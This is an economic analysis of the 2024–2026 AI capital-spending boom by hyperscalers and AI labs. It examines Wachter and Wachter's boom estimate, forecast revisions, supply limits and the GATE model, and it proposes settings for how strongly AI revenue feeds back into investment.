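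A 1.4-fold boom still requires much more income than AI was producing. If we add each year's actual spending to the starting capital and subtract 25 percent a year for wear, capital reaches about $900 billion at the end of 2025. The extra $280 billion has to bring in about $112 billion a year, while owners of AI computing earned about $43 billion from AI in 2025, before paying for electricity and staff.

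The 1.4 figure is a better measure than 2.7 of what the companies had staked on AI by the end of 2025. But it may understate what managers believed, because they may have wanted more data centers than they could build in two years.

### Whether the beliefs are correct

The calculation shows only what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong. In the late 1990s, companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers then needed. If AI proved similarly disappointing, the buildout would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history." Customers wouldn't pay for more AI, share prices would fall, and some companies might default on their debts.

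A listener on the Capitol Forum call suggested that the paper simply assumes the investments are rational, and Jessica Wachter agreed. She defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies have invested quite successfully over the past 20 years. Another listener asked whether companies might build too much because they expect a government rescue. She replied that the model leaves this out and that a rescue would be "ridiculous."

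A fairly modest overestimate of returns could explain the spending through 2025. Under the model's investment rule, companies that overestimated the yearly return on new equipment by about 8 percentage points would expand their capital 1.4-fold even if productivity had not changed. A 2.7-fold expansion would require an overestimate of about 19 points.

A mistaken belief could also have lasting effects. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models investors who start out too optimistic about AI and gradually learn from disappointing results. While they are optimistic, share prices are high and companies build quickly. The new AI capital does work that people did before, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes a large stock of capital affordable even after share prices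 fall. But if investors lose their optimism before companies have built enough, the economy returns to its earlier, smaller stock of capital.

Caballero doesn't estimate how overvalued AI companies are, or whether they have built enough to reach the high-capital outcome. But his model shows that investors can spend heavily and still be wrong, and that the data centers may remain even if they are. Jessica Wachter makes a similar point about fiber-optic cables, which eventually became useful. Under her paper's assumptions, however, AI chips lose more than half their value in three years, so they can't sit unused until demand grows, as the cables did.

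### Rivalry and restraint

Companies may also build too much because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showing that companies in a winner-take-all research race can together invest more than the prize justifies. The hyperscalers are building for many of the same customers, so their total spending could exceed what any consistent market forecast would support.

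They reply with the table of separate company factors, arguing that each company's own spending implies a large boom even if the company acts as though it will be the only survivor. This reply isn't fully convincing, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will also want more capital. Suppose five companies have $100 billion of capital each and the market will support a 50 percent expansion. If every company expects to double its sales, each will build until it has $200 billion. The formula then gives each a factor of 2.0, although the market justifies only 1.5.

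Managers may also invest too little because they dislike risk, prefer to keep things as they are, or hold back supply to keep prices high. In that case the true boom is larger than the spending suggests. Some executives expect far more than 2.7. Wachter and Wachter interpret Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion to yearly output, which would take about three more booms of the same size.

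In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call the estimate of 2.7 a lower bound on the gain managers expect, because the model assumes that competition removes all profit beyond the required return. If managers expect extra profit, they must believe in a larger boom. The slides also call 2.7 an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* similarly warns that overbuilding or a race would make the estimate too high, and it describes the scenario with no further booms as the most useful for decisions.

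### Asset lives and the starting point

The assumption that equipment lasts four years also matters. Microsoft and Alphabet extended the expected life of servers in their accounts from four years to six, and Meta extended it to five and a half. Amazon had also moved to six years but went back to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast. Wachter and Wachter test a mix of long-lived buildings and five-year equipment that loses 15 percent of its value a year, which lowers the factor to 2.2.

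They keep 2.7 as their main estimate because they consider the boom a real change that shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. But they measure the boom only with this formula, which requires an asset life. If the equipment does last longer, 2.2 is the better estimate.

The starting point is harder to settle. Wachter and Wachter note that some of the 2022 capex wasn't for AI, so the companies started with less than $620 billion of AI capital, which implies a larger boom. But they use a flat baseline, which overstates the boom by counting ordinary growth in later years as a response to AI.

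The table shows how these choices change the result. The figures 2.7 and 2.2 are from the paper, and the rest are this report's calculations.

| Assumption | Factor, 2024–25 | Factor, 2024–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main assumptions | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Equipment loses 40 percent of its value a year | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary capex would have grown 10 percent a year | 1.3 | 2.5 |
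| Capital grows when the companies actually spend | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| AI spending only, starting from $36 billion in 2023 | 3.0 | – |

Timing raises the longer estimate because so much of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, leaving the new equipment little time to wear out. Wachter and Wachter's slides give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for a later expansion.

Counting only AI spending has the largest effect. This calculation uses the central estimates of $125 billion for 2024 and $300 billion for 2025, and assumes that AI spending had been steady at its 2023 level, although it had just tripled. The 1.4 figure therefore describes growth in the companies' whole stock of capital. Their AI equipment grew much faster, from a poorly measured starting point.

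### Why spending accelerated

Companies can't realistically build all the capital they want in one year. Economists usually model this with adjustment costs, which rise steeply as a company builds faster, so the company spreads its expansion over several years. Wachter and Wachter point out that this approach doesn't fit the AI boom. After a single shock, the gap between the capital companies have and the capital they want is widest at the start, so investment should begin high and then slow, but actual spending accelerated.

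The table compares the two patterns for a 2.7-fold boom. The middle row assumes companies close a third of the remaining gap each year, the rate the paper uses for later years.

| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with all catching up in 2024 | 1,203 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| Model, with a third of the gap closed each year | 504 | 475 | 456 | 443 |
| Actual spending, then forecasts | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

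The most direct explanation is that managers repeatedly raised their targets. If so, there was a series of smaller surprises before 2024 rather than a single boom, and spending in 2025 reflected what managers believed then, not what they came to believe by 2027.

Companies may also have become more confident about future breakthroughs. In the model, a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold productivity boom raises desired capital by 78 percent before the boom happens, because companies want to be ready for it. If managers already had such odds in mind, a productivity boom of about 1.9-fold, with a 50 percent chance of another that size, would be enough to justify the same 2.7-fold expansion.

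### The record of forecasts

Forecasts of capital spending are direct evidence that expectations changed. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), analysts' average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that spending would grow about 20 percent that year. It grew more than 50 percent both times.

*AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) collects earlier forecasts in dollars. Kindig is an investment analyst who owns shares in chip companies, so her predictions deserve some caution, but her figures for past years agree with other counts. The companies' own forecast for 2025 comes from *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (The Irish Times, 2025). Business Insider reported Morgan Stanley's early forecast for 2026, and Morningstar reported the analysts' forecasts from mid-2025. The latest guidance comes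 from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally on the Platformonomics blog.

The table covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, although some of the analysts' forecasts may include a slightly different group.

| Year | Forecast | $ billions | Outcome ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Analysts, early estimate | about 200 | about 250 |
| 2025 | Analysts, September 2024 | 253 | 410–416 |
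| 2025 | The companies, February 2025 | over 320 | 410–416 |
| 2025 | Analysts, mid-2025 | 350 | 410–416 |
| 2026 | Morgan Stanley, November 2024 | 337 | 720–740 (guidance) |
| 2026 | Analysts, mid-2025 | 402 | 720–740 (guidance) |
| 2026 | Analysts, late 2025 | 527 | 720–740 (guidance) |
| 2026 | The companies, January 2026 | over 640 | 720–740 (guidance) |

Every forecast of capital spending was too low, and analysts kept expecting growth to slow. Goldman Sachs reported that in December 2025 they predicted annual growth would fall from 75 percent to 25 percent by the end of 2026. According to Fitzgerald, it was 84 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

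The companies' own forecasts show what managers believed more directly than analysts' mistakes do, because analysts don't decide what to build. The companies may have given cautious figures in February 2025 to avoid alarming shareholders, but they went on to spend about $90 billion more than they had forecast, which suggests that their plans grew during the year. There is less evidence for 2024 because the companies gave few figures for their plans. Early that year, Amazon's finance chief told analysts that capex would rise but declined to give a number, Bisnow reported.

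*The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) found that analysts had raised their spending forecasts for the five hyperscalers' 2027 fiscal years by an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

Analysts now expect capex to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, spending about $1.2 trillion a year maintains almost $5 trillion of capital. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies keep spending at that rate only if a second boom follows the first 2.7-fold boom. Without a second boom, yearly spending falls to $441 billion, about 60 percent below Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027.

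According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), earlier investment booms ended when companies cut back because the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Until then, they had kept building even as interest rates rose. Large upward revisions don't rule out a sudden fall in spending, because managers can lower their expectations just as quickly as they raised them.

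### Supply limits

Spending could also have accelerated without any change in beliefs. Managers may have wanted 2.7 times as much capital from the beginning but been unable to get enough chips, buildings and electricity. Spending would then have risen as suppliers expanded. Wachter and Wachter say that a better model of adjustment costs would have to include manufacturing times and access to power.

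The shortages that Microsoft and Amazon reported in 2024 and 2025 have continued. Fitzgerald reports that late deliveries led Microsoft in October to cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion. According to Kindig, Amazon expects shortages to last through 2027.

But shortages alone don't explain the forecasts. If managers and analysts had known in 2024 that companies wanted far more data centers and were only waiting for supplies, they would have predicted rapid growth for the following years. Instead, the initial forecast for 2026 that Kindig cites was $284 billion, only 12 percent above the forecast for 2025. Either demand for data centers grew more than expected or suppliers expanded much faster than expected. The errors were large and persistent, so expectations about demand probably changed too.

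Shortages also raise prices, so part of the recent increase in spending bought no extra equipment. Amazon raised its 2026 forecast by $20 billion to cover more expensive memory chips, according to Kindig. Meta raised its forecast by $10 billion in April, citing higher component prices as the main reason. Wachter and Wachter don't adjust for inflation, which they consider small. If equipment cost 20 percent more in 2026 and 2027 than before, their factor would fall from 2.7 to 2.4.

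### Revenue as a reason to revise

AI sales may have caused some of the upward revisions. The cash itself was too small to matter much in 2025, but sales are also evidence of future demand. Jessica Wachter told Barron's that the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue already shows that people will pay for these services, and that she doubts the existing data centers are an especially risky investment.

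A small amount of unexpected revenue can justify a lot of investment. Suppose the companies have $900 billion of capital and earn $10 billion more from AI than they expected. If this persuades managers that productivity is 5 percent higher than they had thought, they will want 5 percent more capital, or $45 billion, which is $4.50 of new capital for each dollar of unexpected revenue.

The revisions in 2026 are consistent with this explanation. The four companies' forecasts for the year rose from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, while the labs' revenue was growing extremely fast. Amazon's memory costs account for roughly a fifth of that increase. Better coding models and large new contracts arrived in the same months, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the rest was a response to revenue.

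## What feedback strength the record supports in models

A model of AI growth in which investment depends on AI revenue needs a feedback strength (φ), which is the extra AI investment that one extra dollar of AI revenue causes. For the hyperscalers, the record from 2023 to 2025 fits a central value of about $1, but anything from zero to about $4 is defensible. In 2025, AI spending rose by $7 for each added dollar of revenue, which is well above even the top of that range.

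### Three ways to set AI investment

Under the simplest rule, companies reinvest a fixed share of their revenue, or the whole economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, so a fall in sales automatically cuts building. Friar's account of OpenAI, in which revenue pays for the next round of computing, follows similar logic. But spending can't exceed 100 percent of revenue without outside money, and the hyperscalers spent about 700 percent of AI revenue.

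A modeler can instead impose a spending path from outside. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mostly takes this approach. He estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how fast developers increase the effective compute behind the largest AI model, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms:

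*effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent*

Effective compute rises 7.8-fold if software becomes twice as good, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, and spending triples. The model's user chooses how fast spending grows. But Davidson's model includes some feedback, because AI that automates work raises GDP, and spending grows with GDP. In his best-guess scenario, the transition takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 years with AI's help. Some of that difference comes from AI speeding up research, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra money.

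A spending path can also come from past data. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) builds a stock of AI capital from Stanford University's figures for worldwide corporate AI investment from 2013 to 2024. An imposed path can match actual spending exactly, but it can't show how much companies would cut if their sales fell short of expectations.

The third approach is forward-looking choice, in which investment depends on what it is expected to earn later. Wachter and Wachter use this approach for the hyperscalers. They assume that companies can always raise the money they need, so cash from AI sales has no separate effect on investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the same approach to the world economy.

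### How GATE chooses investment

In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy, and there are no companies. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also splits computing power between training AI models and running them. The planner aims to give people the most benefit from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

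Because the model has no companies, it has no AI revenue, lenders or share prices. A modeler could add a dollar of output and see how much more the planner invests, but that would measure the response to higher total output, not to higher AI revenue.

Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. Let *x* be the computing power that the planner installs in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. With GATE's default settings:

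*spending / normal cost of the existing stock = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / 8*

Installing computing equal to a tenth of the existing stock costs $1.34 for every dollar's worth at normal prices. That rises to $3.75 for half the existing stock and $10 for an amount equal to all of it. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgment, reasoning that chip production is harder to expand than ordinary industry.

In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power it takes to automate each task. An optional setting lets the user make this uncertain, for example by specifying a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it reaches all of them. The planner can't tell which is true until automation passes 30 percent, when it rules out the first possibility and revises its investment. This is the closest GATE comes to revenue acting as news, because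 results change investment by changing the planner's beliefs.

GATE's early investment path is far above actual spending. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. That is about 80 times the central estimate of actual AI capital spending that year, $300 billion. Lowering the returns to research to reflect benefits that developers can't capture barely changes the result. Adding uncertainty as well reduces investment to about 15 percent of world output, which is still more than 50 times the actual figure.

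The planner invests so much because full automation could do work that now pays people around $50 trillion a year. Real companies would capture only part of that value. They may also expect new taxes or regulation, or doubt that robots will soon do physical work cheaply. Potlogea and Ho can't say which reason matters most, but they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, because the gap could just as easily come from something missing in the model.

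An economist's review published by Epoch AI recommends adding to GATE taxes, subsidies and similar forces that push investment away from the planner's choice. The reviewer notes that companies might even invest too much if they are competing for a monopoly. In *Comments from Ryan*, a second reviewer thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories. Epoch AI recommends GATE for general patterns but warns that its numerical predictions are unreliable, so it is a poor source for an estimate of feedback strength in the 2020s.

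### A minimal feedback loop

A much smaller model makes the role of φ easier to see. Let *K* be the stock of AI capital at the start of a year and *K′* the stock a year later. A fraction δ of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and each dollar of capital brings in ρ dollars of revenue, *R*. Companies invest *I*, which includes *E*, the amount they spend because of what they expect to earn later:

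*K′ = (1 − δ)K + I*

*R = ρK*

*I = φR + E*

Putting the second and third equations into the first gives:

*growth of capital = φρ − δ + E/K*

If companies spend nothing on expectations, *E* is zero and capital grows at φρ − δ.

Suppose δ is 0.25 and ρ is 0.3, so $100 of capital brings in $30 of revenue and loses $25 of its value each year. If companies reinvest half their revenue, they add $15 and finish the year with $90 of capital, a fall of 10 percent. If they reinvest all of it, capital grows 5 percent. For capital to grow 70 percent, they have to spend $95, about 3.2 times their revenue, so $65 has to come from other sources.

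### The loop with measured values

If companies had no AI capital before 2022 and the stock depreciates by a quarter each year, the central estimates of AI capital spending imply a stock of $158 billion at the start of 2025 and $419 billion at the end. The owners of computing earned about $43 billion from AI in 2025, or 27 cents per dollar of capital at the start of the year.

With ρ at 0.27, reinvesting half of revenue shrinks the capital stock by 11 percent a year, and reinvesting all of it grows the stock by only 2 percent. The stock actually grew by 165 percent in 2025, which requires a φ of 7.0 if *E* is zero. In that case φ is just spending divided by revenue, so this value isn't a new finding.

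The depreciation rate is uncertain. Brightman (2026), of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that more than half of the hyperscalers' projected 2026 capex only replaces obsolete hardware. The hyperscalers had about $900 billion of capital of all kinds at the end of 2025, and Wachter and Wachter forecast their 2026 capex at $755 billion. For Brightman's claim to hold, that capital would have to lose over 40 percent of its value in a year. The table shows the AI capital stock recalculated at several depreciation rates.

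| Yearly depreciation | Revenue per dollar of capital | Growth if companies reinvest all AI revenue | φ needed for 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*) | 0.26 | +16% | 3.1 |
| 25% (Wachter and Wachter) | 0.27 | +2% | 3.5 |
| 30% (GATE) | 0.28 | −2% | 3.6 |
| 40% (close to Brightman's claim) | 0.29 | −11% | 3.9 |

Even with the slowest depreciation, the growth in the table is far below what happened. Even this growth is overstated, because companies have to pay for electricity and staff before they can reinvest anything.

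### Why the observed ratio is not the feedback strength

It is tempting to set φ to 7, the observed marginal spending ratio. But the loop's third equation implies:

*ΔI / ΔR = φ + ΔE / ΔR*

In 2025, AI spending rose by $175 billion and AI revenue by $25 billion. These figures fit a φ of zero if spending on expectations rose by the full $175 billion, a φ of 1 if it rose by $150 billion, and a φ of 4 if it rose by $75 billion. Nobody can observe *E*, so the two totals can't show which value of φ is right.

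A simulation shows that a high ratio can appear without any feedback. In it, companies fix their spending for 2023 to 2025 in advance, regardless of revenue, and each dollar of capital brings in 30 cents a year.

| $ billions, except ratios | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, fixed in advance | 36 | 125 | 300 |
| Capital at the start of the year | 11 | 44 | 158 |
| Simulated revenue | 3 | 13 | 47 |
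| Simulated marginal spending ratio | – | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Measured marginal spending ratio | – | 6.8 | 7.0 |

The simulated ratios are about as large as the measured ones, even though φ is zero. Revenue rises with spending because data centers earn money after companies build them.

A common cause of revenue and spending can also raise the ratio. Suppose a better coding model brings in $10 billion of revenue and also leads companies to spend $60 billion more on building than they had planned. If φ is 1, the revenue causes another $10 billion of spending. Spending rises by $70 billion in total, so the ratio is 7.

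The circular financing that Grogan describes has the same effect, because a cloud company's decision to back a lab raises both its AI revenue and its capital spending.

The revenue figures may also be too narrow. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon told investors in October 2026 that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. If so, AI sales bring in extra income that isn't labeled as AI, and the ratio is overstated.

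Some spending clearly belongs in *E*. Meta said in the same month that its Muse AI takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects Muse to be profitable once revenue grows. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six companies had spent since 2024 and what they had earned from AI. If φ is 1 or less, spending on expectations was at least as large as that gap.

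### Settings for hyperscalers and labs

No study has estimated φ, so the settings below are judgments. For labs, φ counts the extra computing bill rather than extra capital spending.

| Setting | Hyperscalers | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.3 |
| Central | 1 | 1 |
| High | 4 | 2.5 |

A feedback strength of zero is realistic for the hyperscalers because they had plenty of money from sources other than AI. Meta also raised its capital spending about as fast as the cloud sellers did, despite having almost no AI sales, and Microsoft's spending plans did not follow surprises in its AI revenue.

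The high setting comes from the accelerator theory, in which companies add capacity in proportion to demand. At 27 cents of revenue per dollar of capital, a company needs about $3.70 of capital to serve another dollar of yearly sales. If it treats each extra dollar of revenue as a sign that customers would buy another dollar's worth, it will invest about $3.70 in response. This is plausible when capacity is short, and *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Amazon says its cloud business has sold out into 2028. A value above 4 is hard to justify without attributing to revenue some investment that better models or earlier plans caused.

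In the central setting, only unexpected revenue growth changes managers' plans. If a quarter of the growth is unexpected, and companies invest $4 for each unexpected dollar, φ averages $1 of investment per dollar of revenue growth. The quarter is a guess, and if half the growth were unexpected, φ would be $2. The cash from the added revenue probably does little to raise investment while companies have money to spare.

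The evidence for this range is thin, since it covers only five companies and two yearly changes and includes no sharp fall in AI revenue. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, and modelers should run all three settings.

The choice has large effects. Suppose AI revenue falls $10 billion short for one year, after which each dollar of capital again earns its usual 27 cents. The table shows how much less capital the hyperscalers have as a result.

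| Missing capital ($ billions) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| φ = 4 | 40 | 73 | 135 |

When φ is 4, not building a data center now also means fewer data centers later, because its revenue would have helped pay for them. This loss keeps growing whenever φ is above δ/ρ, or about 0.9. When φ is 1, it grows so slowly that it is almost constant.

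These results assume that every new data center earns as much as the old ones, which can't last. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the next dollar of capital brings in a third as much as the average dollar. The missing capital would then grow by 11 percent a year with a φ of 4 and shrink by 16 percent a year with a φ of 1. A model with a φ of 4 should also let ρ fall as capital grows.

For labs, the best evidence is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills each rose by about $1.20 per added dollar of revenue between 2024 and 2025. Investor funding made this possible, and Peck reports that Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was nearly twice its revenue. The central setting is a little lower, at 1, because some of the increase came from funding rounds and contracts that labs had agreed earlier.

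The low setting of 0.3 is close to the 27-cent rise in Anthropic's bill for each added dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. The high setting assumes that a lab spends the whole extra dollar, plus any equity that dollar helps it raise. Anthropic raised $1.38 per dollar of run rate in May 2026, which would bring the total to about $2.40.

In a model with both labs and cloud companies, the two settings multiply, because labs use customer revenue to rent more computing and cloud companies build in response to the rent. Each dollar a customer pays a lab leads to $1 of building when both settings are at their central values, and $10 when both are at their high values. The latter is close to the $13 by which AI spending rose for each dollar added to the labs' revenue in 2025. Expectations would then explain little of the increase, so modelers shouldn't combine the two high settings.

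The hyperscalers' setting matters more for total capacity, since they own most of the world's AI computing.

### A test on 2026

The 2026 figures offer a partial test of these settings, which describe spending decisions made before those figures were available. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $515 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The four companies' October guidance plus Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion forecast for Oracle totals $785 billion to $805 billion for the full year.

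Some of that capex isn't for AI. If ordinary capex grows another 10 percent, to $166 billion, AI spending comes to about $620 billion to $640 billion. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts AI's share of the five companies' 2026 capex at about 75 percent, which implies AI spending of $590 billion to $600 billion.

The simplest prediction holds spending based on expectations at its 2025 level and lets investment respond to the previous year's rise in revenue. AI revenue rose by $25 billion in 2025, so the prediction for 2026 is $300 billion plus φ times $25 billion.

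| Rule | AI spending in 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Companies reinvest all of their 2025 AI revenue and spend nothing else | 43 |
| Low setting, φ = 0 | 300 |
| Central setting, φ = 1 | 325 |
| High setting, φ = 4 | 400 |
| Observed ratio used as feedback strength, φ = 7 | 475 |
| Spending stays at 16.7 times the previous year's revenue, as in 2025 | 717 |
| Estimate from company guidance | 590–640 |

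The predictions are far too low at every setting of φ. At the central setting, revenue growth accounts for $25 billion of the roughly $300 billion increase in capital spending, and at the high setting it accounts for about a third. Most of the increase must have come from higher expectations or rising equipment costs.

Companies may have responded to revenue as it arrived in 2026, though. If the $419 billion of AI capital at the end of 2025 earned 27 cents per dollar, revenue would reach about $114 billion in 2026, more than the $50 billion to $100 billion a year that *AI Capex Arms Race* gives. With revenue up by $71 billion, the central setting predicts $371 billion of spending. The high setting predicts $583 billion, which is nearly enough.

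The dates of the companies' forecasts are evidence against this explanation. In January, before they had earned the new revenue, the four companies planned to spend more than $640 billion in 2026. Only the $80 billion to $100 billion that they added later could be a response to revenue during the year. Amazon added $20 billion of that for more expensive memory chips. Subtracting it leaves $60 billion to $80 billion, or about $0.80 to $1.10 for each dollar of the simulated rise in revenue.

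That is close to the central setting but supports it only weakly, because the revenue figure comes from the feedback loop and better models could also have caused the revisions. If managers had expected half of the new revenue, their response to each dollar of unexpected revenue would have been twice as large.

Two rules that involve no causal claim did much better. The first keeps spending at 16.7 times the previous year's revenue and overshoots by 12 to 22 percent. For the second, Epoch AI extended the growth trend since 2023 and projected $770 billion of total capex for the five companies, within 5 percent of the current figure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the same method predicted $155.1 billion for the first quarter, when actual spending was $156.1 billion. A trend can be an excellent forecast while growth continues, but it doesn't show what companies would do if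 AI revenue fell.

For labs, the result depends even more on timing. Anthropic's revenue rose by $4.2 billion in 2025, so the central setting predicts about $11.5 billion of computing spending in 2026. The company spent $8.9 billion in the first half, an annual pace of about $18 billion, which matches the high setting. But its revenue was also growing very quickly, and comparing the annualized first half of 2026 with 2025 gives only 38 cents of extra computing spending per extra dollar of revenue, close to the low setting. A model of labs should therefore use quarterly steps and current revenue, because last year's revenue is badly out of date.

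### Separating revenue, expectations and access to money

A single constant φ combines two different effects of revenue. Revenue changes what companies want to build, and it changes what they can afford. A better model calculates the two separately:

*desired investment = E + n × (revenue − expected revenue)*

*available money = cash from other businesses + m × revenue + outside finance*

*n* is how much companies build in response to each dollar of unexpected AI revenue, and *m* is the share of AI revenue left after running costs. Actual investment is the smaller of the two totals.

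When companies have plenty of money, desired investment is less than the funds available, so an extra dollar of revenue affects investment only if it is a surprise. When money runs short, φ becomes *m* plus the extra finance that each dollar of revenue helps a company raise. Suppose the hyperscalers want to spend $650 billion and can find only $600 billion. If AI revenue rises by $10 billion and half is left after costs, they build $5 billion more, so φ is 0.5. If the higher revenue also leads lenders to provide another $20 billion, φ is 2.5.

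When money is short, AI investment also depends on other income. In this example, a $50 billion fall in cash from advertising would cut AI investment by $50 billion, even if AI sales hadn't changed. A model with one φ for AI revenue would leave out this effect.

The hyperscalers were much closer to this situation by late 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, with a $60 billion plan behind it, according to Second Order by TKN. But Amazon told investors it could fund its plans, and Microsoft still had cash left after capex in the third quarter. Companies will run short at different times, so a model should treat them separately or let φ change gradually.

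Spending also can't fall as quickly as revenue. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not started. A model in which investment falls immediately after a bad year would exaggerate the first year's fall, so it should limit cuts to spending that companies haven't already committed to.
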